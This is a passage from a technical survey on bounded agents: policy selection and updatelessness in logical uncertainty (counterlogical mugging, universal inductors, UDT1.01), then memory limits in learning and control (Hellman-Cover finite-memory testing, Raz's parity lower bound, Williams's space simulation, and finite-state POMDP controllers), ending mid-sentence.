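One fix is to choose the policy before the agent learns the facts that cause trouble. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), the agent runs a logical inductor up to an early stage $f(n)$ and uses its prices to choose a policy. The inductor then continues to stage $n$, and the policy selects an action based on the later prices. The early market doesn't have to predict those prices, because the policy takes them as input.

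In the counterlogical mugging, an early market that can't compute the digit prices "odd" at about one half. It values paying at 4,950 and chooses a policy that pays, which the agent follows even after computing the digit. The method also handles the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent lost the large reward because it could look up the prediction. As long as the predictor can follow the short computation that selects the policy, it responds to that policy, so the early market does best to select one that takes 5.

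The method's success depends on the choice of $f$. If the early stage is too late, the market's prices already reflect the digit, and the agent refuses to pay. If it is too early, the prices may be almost arbitrary. If "odd" were priced at 0.999 for no good reason, the value of paying would be $0.001 \times 10{,}000 - 0.999 \times 100 = -89.9$, and the agent would also refuse. A slower-growing $f$ covers more digits, but the agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on this choice. *Predictable Exploration* had already proposed deciding at the earliest stage where the agent can do so sensibly, but could not define "sensibly".

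Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage, $f(f(n))$, decide how to use stage $f(n)$. Demski replied that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts a choice should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

The method doesn't solve Troll Bridge. Demski sketches a proof, which he hadn't checked in detail, that any early stage that keeps growing will eventually include the argument against crossing. The agent also can't keep reasoning about which policy to use after it has chosen one. A clever policy might adopt the behaviour of better policies it discovers later, but nothing ensures that the early market will choose a policy that does this sensibly.

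### Universal inductors

A Bayesian agent can solve the mugging by going back to its prior. Logical inductors have no obvious prior to go back to, and researchers hoped that universal inductors would supply one. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a universal inductor as roughly a logical inductor that sees no theorems and whose prices must also form a proper probability distribution at every stage. If it is conditioned on the theorems of arithmetic, it behaves like a logical inductor for arithmetic. Researchers hoped to choose policies using the unconditioned distribution.

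This fails because the distribution expresses uncertainty about which theory is true, not about what a computation will output. A short program generates the digits of $\pi$, and a longer program is needed to generate a sequence that follows $\pi$ for a long time and then departs from it. So once the inductor has been given enough early digits, it assigns high probability to the true later digits, even without any axioms of arithmetic. Going back to this prior therefore doesn't make the agent ignorant of the digit.

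*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out what such an agent would do. With the stakes used here, a policy of paying is worth nearly 10,000 if the digit is even, so the agent adopts it. If the digit is odd, the policy is worth about $-100$, so the agent refuses. It might therefore collect 10,000 whenever the digit is even and never pay, for an average of 5,000. To do this, it would have to conclude, when asked to pay, that the predictor is only imagining the situation.

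Whether this works depends on how the predictor imagines an odd digit. Suppose the digit is even. The predictor changes any calculations of the digit it finds inside the agent so that they give an odd digit, then checks whether the agent would pay. An agent that computes the digit in a disguised way that the predictor misses stays sure that the digit is even, so it would pay and it gets the 10,000. A second agent has the same beliefs and follows the same rule, but computes the digit openly. In the predictor's version, it becomes sure that the digit is odd and refuses, so it doesn't get the reward.

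The post concludes that the problem is unfair and that there is no clean way to suppose that a digit of $\pi$ is different. A universal inductor contains traders that use every efficient method of calculation, so a predictor would have to change more and more of mathematics to deceive all of them about one digit. The example also violates the fairness assumption in *Understanding Trust*, because the reward depends on how the agents think and not only on what they do.

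### Fixed beliefs that can answer new questions

An updateless agent consults its earlier beliefs about situations that its earlier self may never have considered. Diffractor's UDT1.01 series therefore replaces the inductor's finite list of prices with an algorithm that can estimate the probability of any sentence on request. The early beliefs stay fixed in that the algorithm doesn't change, but it may run new computations to answer each query.

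This risks letting extra computation into beliefs that should reflect only early thinking. If the algorithm has unlimited time, it will compute the digit and refuse to pay. Diffractor limits the algorithm's thinking time to a constant multiple of the length of the question. One trillion has 13 decimal digits and one quadrillion has 16, so a question about the quadrillionth digit of $\pi$ gets only slightly more time than one about the trillionth. Neither gets nearly enough time to compute the answer, so the agent pays.

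With this limit, the agent also handles easy questions sensibly. If the predictor bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell as soon as it has read the number, and it refuses to pay. But how long the agent can think depends on how the predictor writes the question. If the predictor writes one billion as a row of a billion ones, the agent gets enough time to compute the billionth digit and keeps its money. Diffractor considers this reasonable, because the agent thinks for about as long as it took to read the question.

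Such beliefs are harder to build because in a logical inductor every price can depend on every other. Diffractor pictures a hotel with infinitely many floors, where sentences of length $n$ have rooms on floor $n$. A trader on a given floor can use only prices from that floor and below, from the same day or earlier. It starts at the bottom, can leave some money on each floor, and carries the rest up. The algorithm can then find the price of any sentence by solving finitely many finite problems.

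Under this restriction, a trader can no longer correct the price of a short sentence by looking at the prices of longer ones. Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to follow the UDT1.01 rule uses a bet that relies on such a correction, and the conflict is unresolved. Traders that bet on very long sentences also wait a very long time to get their money back, so they can trade only on rare days. Diffractor expects early beliefs about extremely long questions to be unavoidably worthless, and thinks the agent should consult a later self about them.

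Demski and colleagues run into a similar problem of size. They want a policy to respond to everything the agent currently believes, but a sentence that lists all of today's prices is longer than any sentence the market has priced. Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction, which they describe, assigns the missing probabilities so that each day's new prices count as an observation. If $Q$ is a possible price list for tomorrow and $Q[\varphi]$ the price it gives $\varphi$, today's price must satisfy

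$$P_{\text{today}}(\varphi) = \sum_Q P_{\text{today}}(\text{tomorrow's list is } Q)\; Q[\varphi]$$

A price of 0.6 meets this condition if tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. But it also meets the condition if the agent is certain that the price will stay at 0.6, which would leave the agent with no idea what further thinking might show. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that additional requirements would give a version of UDT 1.0 that trusts its later selves under logical uncertainty.

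### Learning first and choosing a policy afterwards

An updateless agent needn't ignore everything it learns. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a small example in which the agent pays 1 if a bit is 0 and receives 2 if the bit is 1 and it would have paid. The agent may first look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time. Paying whatever the clue says is worth $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Paying only if the clue is 1 is worth

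$$0.5 \times (0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1) = 0.625$$

so the agent should look at the clue. This holds only if the predictor keeps the clue the same when it imagines the bit coming out differently.

Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a biased coin, which the agent sees tossed a few times before the bet. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. At stakes of 100 and 10,000, it should then pay unless it estimates the probability of the losing side at above about 0.99. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always pay.

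This suggests that in the mugging, the agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy. If the mugging uses a coin, the predictor's procedure determines what is held fixed. This is much harder to tell when the mugging uses a logical fact, such as a digit of $\pi$, because nobody has a satisfactory account of which other calculations would change if that digit were different.

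### The dispute over updatelessness about logic

Martín Soto, a critic of ignoring what one has computed, grants in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that it is exactly right for an agent that simply wants to maximize expected value according to its prior. Defenders add that it would help powerful agents cooperate with weak ones. A weak agent may cooperate only if it can see that the powerful one will decide by simple reasoning, because it can't follow reasoning that uses everything the powerful agent can compute.

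Soto mainly objects that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they keep relying on poor early beliefs and fail to coordinate with one another. The game of chicken shows how coordination can fail. Suppose that if one player stands firm and the other yields, the first gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both stand firm, both lose 10, and if both yield, neither gains or loses anything. A player who thinks the other has a 95% chance of yielding expects $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.45$ from committing early to stand firm, and $-0.05$ from yielding. If both players start with this belief and commit before thinking further, both lose 10. Each also has a reason to commit quickly, because a player who first works out that the other will stand firm does better to yield.

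In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to the argument that the later self should do what an earlier self would have wanted, because in some cases that people use to support updatelessness, including logical ones, no earlier self lacked the relevant knowledge. This objection is convincing for simple facts that the agent has always known, but weaker for the trillionth digit of $\pi$, because the agent existed before it computed the digit and would have accepted the predictor's terms. DiGiovanni also warns that an intention to pay isn't a commitment if the agent can still decide otherwise.

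Others doubt that the goal makes sense. *Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests that these problems are about influencing the calculation the predictor runs, not about caring what happens in mathematically impossible worlds. An agent could then have reason to pay without giving any weight to a world in which the digit is even.

An agent could compromise by ignoring observations when that helps but always acting on the results of computations. It would then pay when the predictor uses a coin and refuse when the predictor uses a digit. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Supporters of this compromise accept losing the 4,950 because they expect counterlogical muggings to be rare. If one seemed likely, the agent could bind itself beforehand, for example by building another agent to carry out the commitment.

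But the boundary between observing and computing isn't always clear. An agent that reads the digit off a calculator's screen has observed something it could have computed. The agent would also have to make any binding commitment before it had thought much about the problem, so the commitment might be a bad one. And if other agents don't accept the compromise, an agent that acts on everything it computes could lose to those that commit first.

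## What an agent with little memory can learn and compute

The agents discussed so far are mostly limited by computing time rather than memory. A logical inductor, for instance, keeps a record of every price it has set. An agent with little memory may see all the evidence it needs and still fail to learn from it, because it can't keep the evidence long enough to combine it.

### Two coins and a few memory states

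Suppose an agent has a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, and at first considers the two equally likely. It watches an endless series of independent tosses and, after each one, guesses which probability is correct. An agent that counts heads and tails is almost never wrong after 1,000 tosses. But these counts grow without limit, and a bounded agent's memory can take only a fixed number $m$ of values, called states.

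Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, work out the best that such an agent can do. After toss $X_n$ the memory changes from $T_{n-1}$ to $T_n = f(T_{n-1}, X_n)$, and the guess depends only on $T_n$. The rule $f$ may use random numbers, but it must stay the same over time. (A memory of this kind that chooses actions is a finite-state controller, which the next section covers.) If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the lowest possible error in the long run is

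$$P^* = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma^{(m-1)/2}}$$

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and $\gamma$ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. The ratio is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for heads and $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ for tails, so $\gamma$ is 2.25. Its square root is 1.5, so the error is $1/(1 + 1.5^{m-1})$.

This is 0.40 for two states, 0.23 for four and 0.06 for eight, and no number of tosses can improve on it. With two states, the agent does no better than by guessing from the latest toss alone.

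The formula for unequal starting probabilities $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ is

$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0 \pi_1 \gamma^{m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{m-1} - 1}$$

provided $\gamma^{m-1}$ is at least as large as the ratio of the larger starting probability to the smaller. If the agent starts out 90% sure that it has the first coin, this condition fails for two or three states. The agent then does best to ignore the tosses and always name the first coin, which is wrong 10% of the time. A fourth state lowers the error only to 9.9%, but eight states lower it to 3.2%.

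To see why no rule can beat the formula, take the share of time the agent spends in each state with the first coin, and divide it by the share with the second coin. A state is good evidence if this ratio is far from 1. Hellman and Cover put the states in order of their ratios and show that the ratio can rise by at most a factor of $\gamma$ from one state to the next, because no single toss separates the coins better than that. Over $m$ states it can rise by at most $\gamma^{m-1}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities of error with the two coins, it follows that

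$$\alpha\beta \ge \gamma^{-(m-1)}(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$$

and setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the first formula.

### Why random transitions help

The obvious rule is a counter that moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, stays put when it has no room to move, and guesses the 0.6 coin in the upper half of its states. If the coin is the 0.6 coin, the agent spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the one below. For four states, the shares of time are in the ratio $1 : 1.5 : 2.25 : 3.375$, so the agent is in the lower half, and therefore wrong, 31% of the time, compared with the theorem's lower bound of 23%.

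The counter does worse because it spends 46% of its time in the two middle states, where its guess is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 23% in the end states. Hellman and Cover therefore keep the agent at the ends for longer. When a toss points toward the other end, the agent leaves an end state only with a small probability $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$ the ratio becomes $1 : 0.015 : 0.0225 : 3.375$, and the error falls to 0.230. Smaller values of $\delta$ bring the error closer to the limit of 0.229, but none reaches it, because with $\delta = 0$ the agent would stay forever at whichever end it reached first.

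The improvement requires more tosses. An agent that has the 0.6 coin but is at the wrong end takes about 8 tosses on average to reach the right end with the plain counter, and about 356 with $\delta = 0.01$. This delay doesn't affect the theorem, which limits memory but allows unlimited tosses. When the number of tosses $n$ is fixed, the agent has to balance the improvement against the delay. Samaniego (1975) finds in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata* that the best $\delta$ then shrinks at the rate $(\ln n)/n$ as $n$ grows.

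A deterministic agent can make up for the lack of random numbers with more states. For these two coins, a counter with 14 states does as well as the best randomized rule with 8, so the deterministic agent needs less than one extra bit of memory. Hellman (1972) shows in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any given problem, the extra memory needed is at most a fixed number of bits, however large the memory. But that number depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Hellman and Cover (1971) prove in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any $m$, there are problems in which every deterministic rule with $m$ states is wrong almost half the time, while a randomized rule with two states is almost never wrong.

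Letting the rule change over time makes an even bigger difference. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes an earlier method of Cover's that uses four states and a clock, and whose error goes to zero. The agent alternates between looking for an unbroken run of heads and an unbroken run of tails, and the runs it looks for gradually get longer. Suppose the $i$-th run must have length $\log_2 i$. The 0.6 coin produces the run of heads with probability about $i^{-0.74}$, and the 0.4 coin with probability about $i^{-1.32}$. The sum over all $i$ is infinite for the 0.6 coin and finite for the 0.4 coin, so the agent sees infinitely many of these runs of heads with the first coin but only finitely many with the second. The reverse holds for runs of tails. An agent that guesses according to the last run it completed therefore eventually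 settles on the right coin.

The agent uses one bit to store its guess and another to record whether the current run is still unbroken, and the clock holds everything else. An agent that had to keep the clock in its own memory would need about $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ tosses, so Berg and colleagues prefer to count the clock as memory.

Hellman and Cover also assume that the agent knows both biases exactly. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) lets an adversary set the bias before every toss, after seeing all earlier tosses and the agent's memory. The adversary must keep the bias within a range that depends on which hypothesis is true. If the ranges are 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4, the lowest possible error is the same as for fixed biases of 0.6 and 0.4. For more complicated sets of distributions, the paper's upper and lower bounds differ by at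 most one state.

An agent needs more states to tell two coins apart when their biases are closer. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) states the theorem that distinguishing a bias of $p$ from one of $p + \varepsilon$ requires a number of states at least proportional to $p(1-p)/\varepsilon$. Halving the gap therefore roughly doubles the number of states, which adds only one bit of memory. Even for biases of 0.505 and 0.495, an agent needs only 111 states, or seven bits, to bring its error down to 10%.

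### Learning a hidden parity

Some rules take far more memory to learn, even when every observation is exact. In parity learning, an agent has to find a hidden string $x$ of $n$ bits. In each sample, the agent sees a random $n$-bit string $a$ and the bit $b = a \cdot x$ modulo 2, which is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $a$ has a 1, and 0 otherwise.

Take $n = 3$ and suppose the agent sees three samples:

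| $a$ | $b$ | Equation (modulo 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ |
| 011 | 1 | $x_2 + x_3 = 1$ |
| 111 | 0 | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 0$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $x_3 = 1$. The second then gives $x_2 = 0$, and the first gives $x_1 = 1$, so the hidden string is 101. No single sample revealed any of these bits, so the agent had to keep several equations in memory at once.

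This method is Gaussian elimination. It needs only slightly more than $n$ samples, but storing $n$ equations takes about $n^2$ bits. A more compact version needs about $n^2/4$ bits. The agent can instead try all $2^n$ strings in turn, dropping each one when a sample contradicts it. It then stores little more than the current candidate, which takes $n$ bits, but for $n = 1{,}000$ it has about $10^{301}$ candidates to try.

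One might expect a method somewhere in between, with moderate memory and a moderate number of samples. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proves that none exists. For any $c$ below $1/20$ there is an $\alpha > 0$ such that an agent with at most $cn^2$ bits of memory and at most $2^{\alpha n}$ samples finds $x$ with probability no greater than about $2^{-\alpha n}$. With $n = 1{,}000$, a memory of $n^2/25$ bits would hold about 40 samples, while Gaussian elimination would find the answer from little more than 1,000. (Raz doesn't give a value for $\alpha$, so the theorem doesn't fix the number of samples needed at any particular $n$.)

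The agent runs short of memory in the middle of learning. It has nothing to store at the start, and the final answer takes only $n$ bits. After $k$ independent equations, its belief state is uniform over the $2^{n-k}$ strings that are still possible. Recording which strings these are takes about $k(n-k)$ bits, which peaks at $n^2/4$ when $k = n/2$.

An agent can reduce this peak by waiting for convenient samples. Raz points out that if about $2^{n/4}$ samples are available, the agent can use only those in which roughly the last quarter of $a$ is all zeros. This leaves a parity problem of length $3n/4$, which takes about $9n^2/64$ bits instead of $n^2/4$, though the number of samples is already exponential in $n$.

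### Why the agent can't get past the middle

Raz's proof begins with agents whose memory states record equations that they know to be true. Pick one state that records $n/5$ independent equations. A new sample can bring the agent closer to that state only if its string $a$ is a combination of strings from those $n/5$ equations and from the ones the agent already holds, which also number at most $n/5$. At most $2^{2n/5}$ of the $2^n$ possible strings qualify, so the probability is at most $2^{-3n/5}$ per sample. The agent needs this to happen $n/5$ times. Unless it sees exponentially many samples, its probability of ever reaching the chosen state is therefore roughly

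$$\left(2^{-3n/5}\right)^{n/5} = 2^{-3n^2/25}$$

If the agent has far fewer than $2^{3n^2/25}$ memory states, it will almost certainly not reach any state that records so many equations, and so it will not find $x$. The harder part of the proof deals with agents that use their memory in some other way. Raz shows that an agent that records equations can imitate any such agent, though it needs many more memory states. The theorem's constant is small enough to allow for the increase.

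The theorem concerns memory and samples together. It doesn't limit how much the agent computes between samples, and it allows the agent's rule to change at every step, so a free clock doesn't help here as it did with the coins. The agent can't revisit a sample it hasn't stored. Relaxing that condition has only a limited benefit. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* cites a result by Garg, Raz and Tal for agents that go through the same samples twice.

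In this 2023 paper's version of the result, such an agent with well under $n^{1.5}$ bits of memory still needs at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ samples, for some constant $c > 0$.

Parity is not a freak case. Raz later proved a general version, which Berg and colleagues describe. Make a table $M$ with a row for each possible rule in a set $\Theta$ and a column for each possible question in a set $\mathcal{X}$, and enter 1 or $-1$ for the answer. Let $\sigma_M$ be the table's largest singular value, which is small if no large group of rules agrees on a large group of questions more than chance would suggest. If

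$$\sigma_M \le |\mathcal{X}|^{1/2}\, |\Theta|^{1/2 - \varepsilon}$$

and $d = \log_2 |\Theta|$, any learner needs either memory of order $(\varepsilon d)^2$ bits or a number of samples exponential in $\varepsilon d$. For parity, $\varepsilon$ is 1/2. Other extensions cover hidden strings with few 1s and, in *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), polynomials of low degree.

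Raz also uses the theorem to build a cipher. Two people share the secret string $x$. For each one-bit message they take a fresh random string $a$, which may be public, and the sender flips the message if $a \cdot x$ is 1. An eavesdropper with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory can't predict the next $a \cdot x$ noticeably better than chance, even after seeing many earlier strings $a$ with their values of $a \cdot x$, as long as the number of messages is less than exponential in $n$. Like the remote digits of $\pi$, these bits follow a fixed rule and still look random. But here the eavesdropper's limit is memory, so more computing time would not help.

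### Recomputing instead of storing

An agent can choose how much of a calculation to store and how much to repeat. Suppose the calculation produces a million intermediate results, each from the one before, and the agent will later need one of them. It can store them all, or store none and repeat up to a million steps. If it stores every thousandth result, it needs room for 1,000 and never has to repeat more than 999 steps. (Results that the agent writes down outside itself belong to the section on notes and trails.)

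This works because the agent can restart from any stored result. In general, a later step may depend on results from many earlier points in the calculation, which makes it much less clear how little memory is enough. For about fifty years, the best general method for a calculation of $t$ steps needed memory of order $t/\log t$. Then Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that order $\sqrt{t \log t}$ is enough. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory for $t = 10^{12}$ from about 25 billion bits to about 6 million.

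The theorem applies to multitape Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on several tapes, moving one cell at a time along each. Williams divides a run of $t$ steps into blocks of $b$ steps. Within one block the machine can reach only about $b$ cells on each tape, so the block's result fits in about $b$ bits. That result depends on the previous block and on the blocks that last used the same stretches of tape. Each of those depends on a few earlier blocks, which gives a tree with the final block at the root and a height of about $t/b$. The same block can appear in the tree many times, and the method recomputes it each time.

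Working through the tree in the obvious way saves nothing, because the agent has to hold a result of $b$ bits at every level, or about $t$ bits in all. Williams instead uses an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which uses the same workspace at every level. A simple identity shows how memory can be useful while it is full of other data. Suppose two registers hold numbers $u$ and $v$ that the agent must not lose, and it wants the product of two results, $x$ and $y$. Then

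$$xy = (u+x)(v+y) - (u+x)v - u(v+y) + uv$$

The agent adds $x$ and $y$ to the registers and later subtracts them, adding each of the four products to a running total along the way. At the end it has $xy$, and the registers again hold $u$ and $v$. But it has to compute both $x$ and $y$ twice, once to add them and once to subtract them.

Cook and Mertz's algorithm does something similar with polynomials that represent whole blocks. It needs about $b$ bits of shared workspace, plus about $\log b$ bits for each level of the tree, so the total is of order

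$$b + \frac{t}{b}\log b$$

Choosing $b$ close to $\sqrt{t \log t}$ makes the two terms about equal and gives the theorem.

One consequence is that a machine with $s$ bits of memory can solve some problems that can't be solved in $s$ steps, or even in $s^{1.9}$ steps. If every problem that needs $s$ bits could be solved in $s^{1.9}$ steps, Williams's method would solve all of them with $s^{0.95}$ bits, apart from a logarithmic factor. That would contradict an older theorem that more memory always allows a machine to solve more problems. The same argument works for any exponent below 2.

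### The price in time

Williams's theorem bounds only memory, and the method is extremely slow. Evaluating the polynomial for a block at a single point takes time exponential in $b$. An agent that has an hour and can do a billion steps a second gets about $2^{42}$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, $b$ can then be at most about 42, which limits the agent to simulating calculations of roughly 200 steps. It could have done those directly with hardly any memory. The theorem shows that an agent short of memory may still be able to reach an answer in principle, but it doesn't give an agent with a deadline a practical way to do so.

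The theorem also assumes that the agent can reread its premises at any time without counting them as part of its memory, which the learner in Raz's theorem can't do. It doesn't cover ordinary computers, because they can jump to any memory address at any step, so a block may depend on too many earlier ones. Williams can extend the result to such machines only if the addresses they will use can be worked out in advance with little memory. Circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates, meet this condition. Shalunov's *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025) gives a more direct proof for them, with memory of order $\sqrt{s \log s}$ for a circuit of $s$ gates.

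Williams leaves open whether saving less memory would allow a much smaller increase in time. Nobody has shown that the exponential increase is unavoidable. As Raz noted in 2016, when an agent can reread its input, the known lower bounds on computing time under a memory limit are less than quadratic in the input's length, even if memory grows only logarithmically with that length.

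## How much history an agent must keep to act well

Learning an unknown rule can take a lot of memory. An agent that already knows how its environment works only has to remember what is relevant to its later choices.

### Why the belief state is enough

The standard model for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As in the opening section, the agent sees only observations that depend on a hidden state. It knows all the probabilities, and its reward depends on the hidden state and its action. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

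Suppose two histories lead to the same belief state $b$. As Kim (2026) explains in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, any later series of actions then has the same probabilities for future states, observations and costs after either history. Knowing which history occurred can't improve the agent's choice. Updating $b$ doesn't require the history either, so the agent can plan as if the belief state were a state it could see:

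$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the expected reward and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief state after action $a$ and observation $o$.

Storing the belief state exactly can take unlimited memory. In the pump example, a red light multiplies the odds that the valve is stuck by 3, and any other light divides them by 7. The odds start at 1/4, so after $r$ red lights and $g$ others they are $3^r/(4 \cdot 7^g)$. Each pair of counts gives different odds, so an operator who keeps inspecting the pump can reach infinitely many belief states, and a finite memory has to merge some of them.

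A window of recent steps is often a good substitute for the full history. Kim assumes that the effect of a wrong starting belief shrinks on average by some factor $\rho < 1$ per step. The average error from using only the last $H$ steps is then at most a constant times $\rho^H$. The window must include the agent's own actions as well as its observations. A robot in the dark, for instance, can keep track of its position only if it remembers how it has moved.

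### A controller with B bits

A finite-state controller with $B$ bits has a memory $Z_t$ that takes at most $2^B$ values. At each step it chooses an action from its memory and the current observation, then updates its memory:

$$A_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid Z_t, O_t), \qquad Z_{t+1} \sim \varphi_t(\cdot \mid Z_t, O_t, A_t)$$

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, measure what the limit costs by

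$$D(B) = V^* - V^*(B)$$

where $V^*$ is the best expected discounted reward with the full history and $V^*(B)$ the best with $B$ bits. The current observation doesn't count towards the $B$ bits. Nor does a clock, since the rules $\pi_t$ and $\varphi_t$ may change with time.

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign points left or right with equal probability. The agent can't see the sign from the junction at the far end. Turning the way the sign pointed earns a reward of 1, and turning the other way earns nothing. Suppose too that the agent can't leave itself a mark on the way (the section on notes and trails drops this assumption).

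Without memory, the agent must behave the same way whichever sign it saw. If it turns left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$. With one reliable bit, it can store the sign and always succeed. Ignoring discounting, $D(0)$ is 1/2 and $D(1)$ is 0. If the bit is right only 90% of the time when the agent reaches the junction, the agent does best by following it, which succeeds 90% of the time.

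The same unreliable bit would be useless if the sign pointed left 95% of the time. When the bit indicates right, the probability that the sign pointed right and the bit is correct is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, while the probability that the sign pointed left and the bit is wrong is $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$. Left is therefore the better choice whatever the bit indicates, and an agent that ignores the bit and always turns left succeeds 95% of the time.

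The length of the corridor matters only if the bit can decay. If the bit flips with probability 0.01 at each step, the probability that it is correct after 100 steps is $\tfrac12(1 + 0.98^{100})$, or about 57%. Keeping three copies and resetting them all to the majority value at each step raises this to about 97%.

An agent that remembers only a window of its last 1,000 observations succeeds just half the time if the corridor is longer than that, because the window no longer includes the sign. Kim's assumption fails here because nothing in the corridor corrects a wrong belief about the sign.

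### How much a memory limit must cost

Kutay and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss by looking for belief states in which the right action depends on something the current observation doesn't show. They sort these belief states into $N$ groups. For any observation, each group has a different right action, and every other action loses at least $\eta$. They leave out belief states where the choice is unclear or matters little. In the remaining belief states, an agent can choose correctly only if its memory and the observation together identify the group.

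Let $E_t$ be the event that the agent is in one of these situations at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ the group. Every controller with $B$ bits then loses at least

$$\gamma^t\, \eta\, P(E_t)\, \max\left(0,\ \frac{H - I_B - 1}{\log_2 N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Theta_t$ after the current observation, in bits, and $I_B$ is the most that any summary of the history with $2^B$ values could reduce it. Both are conditional on $E_t$.

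The $-1$ comes from Fano's inequality, a general result about guessing from incomplete information, and it makes the bound weak when there are few groups. In the corridor, where $N$ is 2 and $H$ is 1, an agent with no memory actually loses 1/2, but the bound is zero. At a junction with eight equally likely exits, an agent with two bits also loses 1/2, and the bound is again $(3-2-1)/3 = 0$.

Counting gives a better bound in these cases. If the observation gives no information about the group, an agent with $2^B$ memory values can give at most $2^B$ different answers. When the $N$ groups are equally likely, it is therefore wrong with probability at least $1 - 2^B/N$.

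Kutay and colleagues use a counting argument of this kind in a tracking problem. A target moves at random around a circle of $K$ positions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the current position. With probability $q$ the sensor shows the position, and otherwise it shows only the latest move. If the sensor never fails and $2^B$ divides $K$, the loss is exactly

$$D(B) = \frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right)$$

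With 16 positions, $q = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that remembers everything earns 10. An agent with three bits of memory earns 4.05 less, and one with four bits also earns 10. The best use of three bits is to store the remainder when the position is divided by 8. The agent can update this remainder exactly after every move, so it only has to guess between two positions.

### Why a running summary can beat a window

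Another example from Kutay and colleagues shows why it matters how an agent uses its bits. A hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.4. At each step the agent sees a copy of it that is wrong with probability 0.2, and earns 1 for guessing the hidden bit correctly. A new hidden bit replaces the old one from time to time, and after $2^B - 1$ steps at the latest. The agent can see how long the current one has been in place.

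The agent needs no evidence beyond that age and the number of 1s seen since the last replacement. The count is never more than $2^B - 1$, so it fits in $B$ bits, and an agent that stores it does as well as one with the full history.

An agent could instead use three bits to store the previous three copies. It would then have to make the same guess after seeing 0000001 as after seeing 1110001, because the last four copies are the same. But the probability that the hidden bit is 1 is less than 0.1% in the first case and about 73% in the second. Kutay and colleagues prove that keeping the count does strictly better than storing recent copies in the same number of bits, for any discount factor and any memory of at least three bits.

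They also propose RECAP, a method for designing controllers. It simulates the environment and chooses up to $2^B$ representative belief states, partly by how much reward the agent would lose by acting on them instead of on its exact beliefs. At each step, the controller updates its stored representative on the new observation, acts, predicts the next state and stores whichever representative is closest to the result.

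Among methods with the same memory, RECAP was best or tied for best on nine of 11 standard test problems and second on the other two. On a problem called 4x4, with four bits, it averaged 3.71, compared with 1.48 for the next best method and 3.73 for a planner with unlimited memory. On another, 4x5x2, it averaged 0.60 compared with 0.10 for the next best method, but the unlimited planner reached 2.08.

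The evidence for RECAP comes mainly from these tests. RECAP's theoretical guarantee holds only if $\gamma\Lambda < 1$, where $\Lambda$ bounds how much an observation can magnify an error in memory. With the settings used in the experiments, $\Lambda$ is at least 98, so the guarantee would cover only agents with a discount factor $\gamma$ of about 0.01 or less, which give almost no weight to rewards after the current step.

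### What a successful agent must have stored

The belief state is sufficient for acting well, but Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results don't show it to be necessary. Nayebi's own theorem concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose a bet wins with probability at least $\tfrac12 + m$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12 - m$ after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way. If a fraction $q$ of the tests involve such a pair and bet, the agent's average regret is at least

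$$q\,\frac{2m}{1+2m}$$

where regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. For the corridor without memory, $q$ is 1 and $m$ is 1/2, which gives the familiar loss of 1/2.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may be in any of several versions of an environment and isn't told which. Their separation theorem applies to two versions under these conditions:

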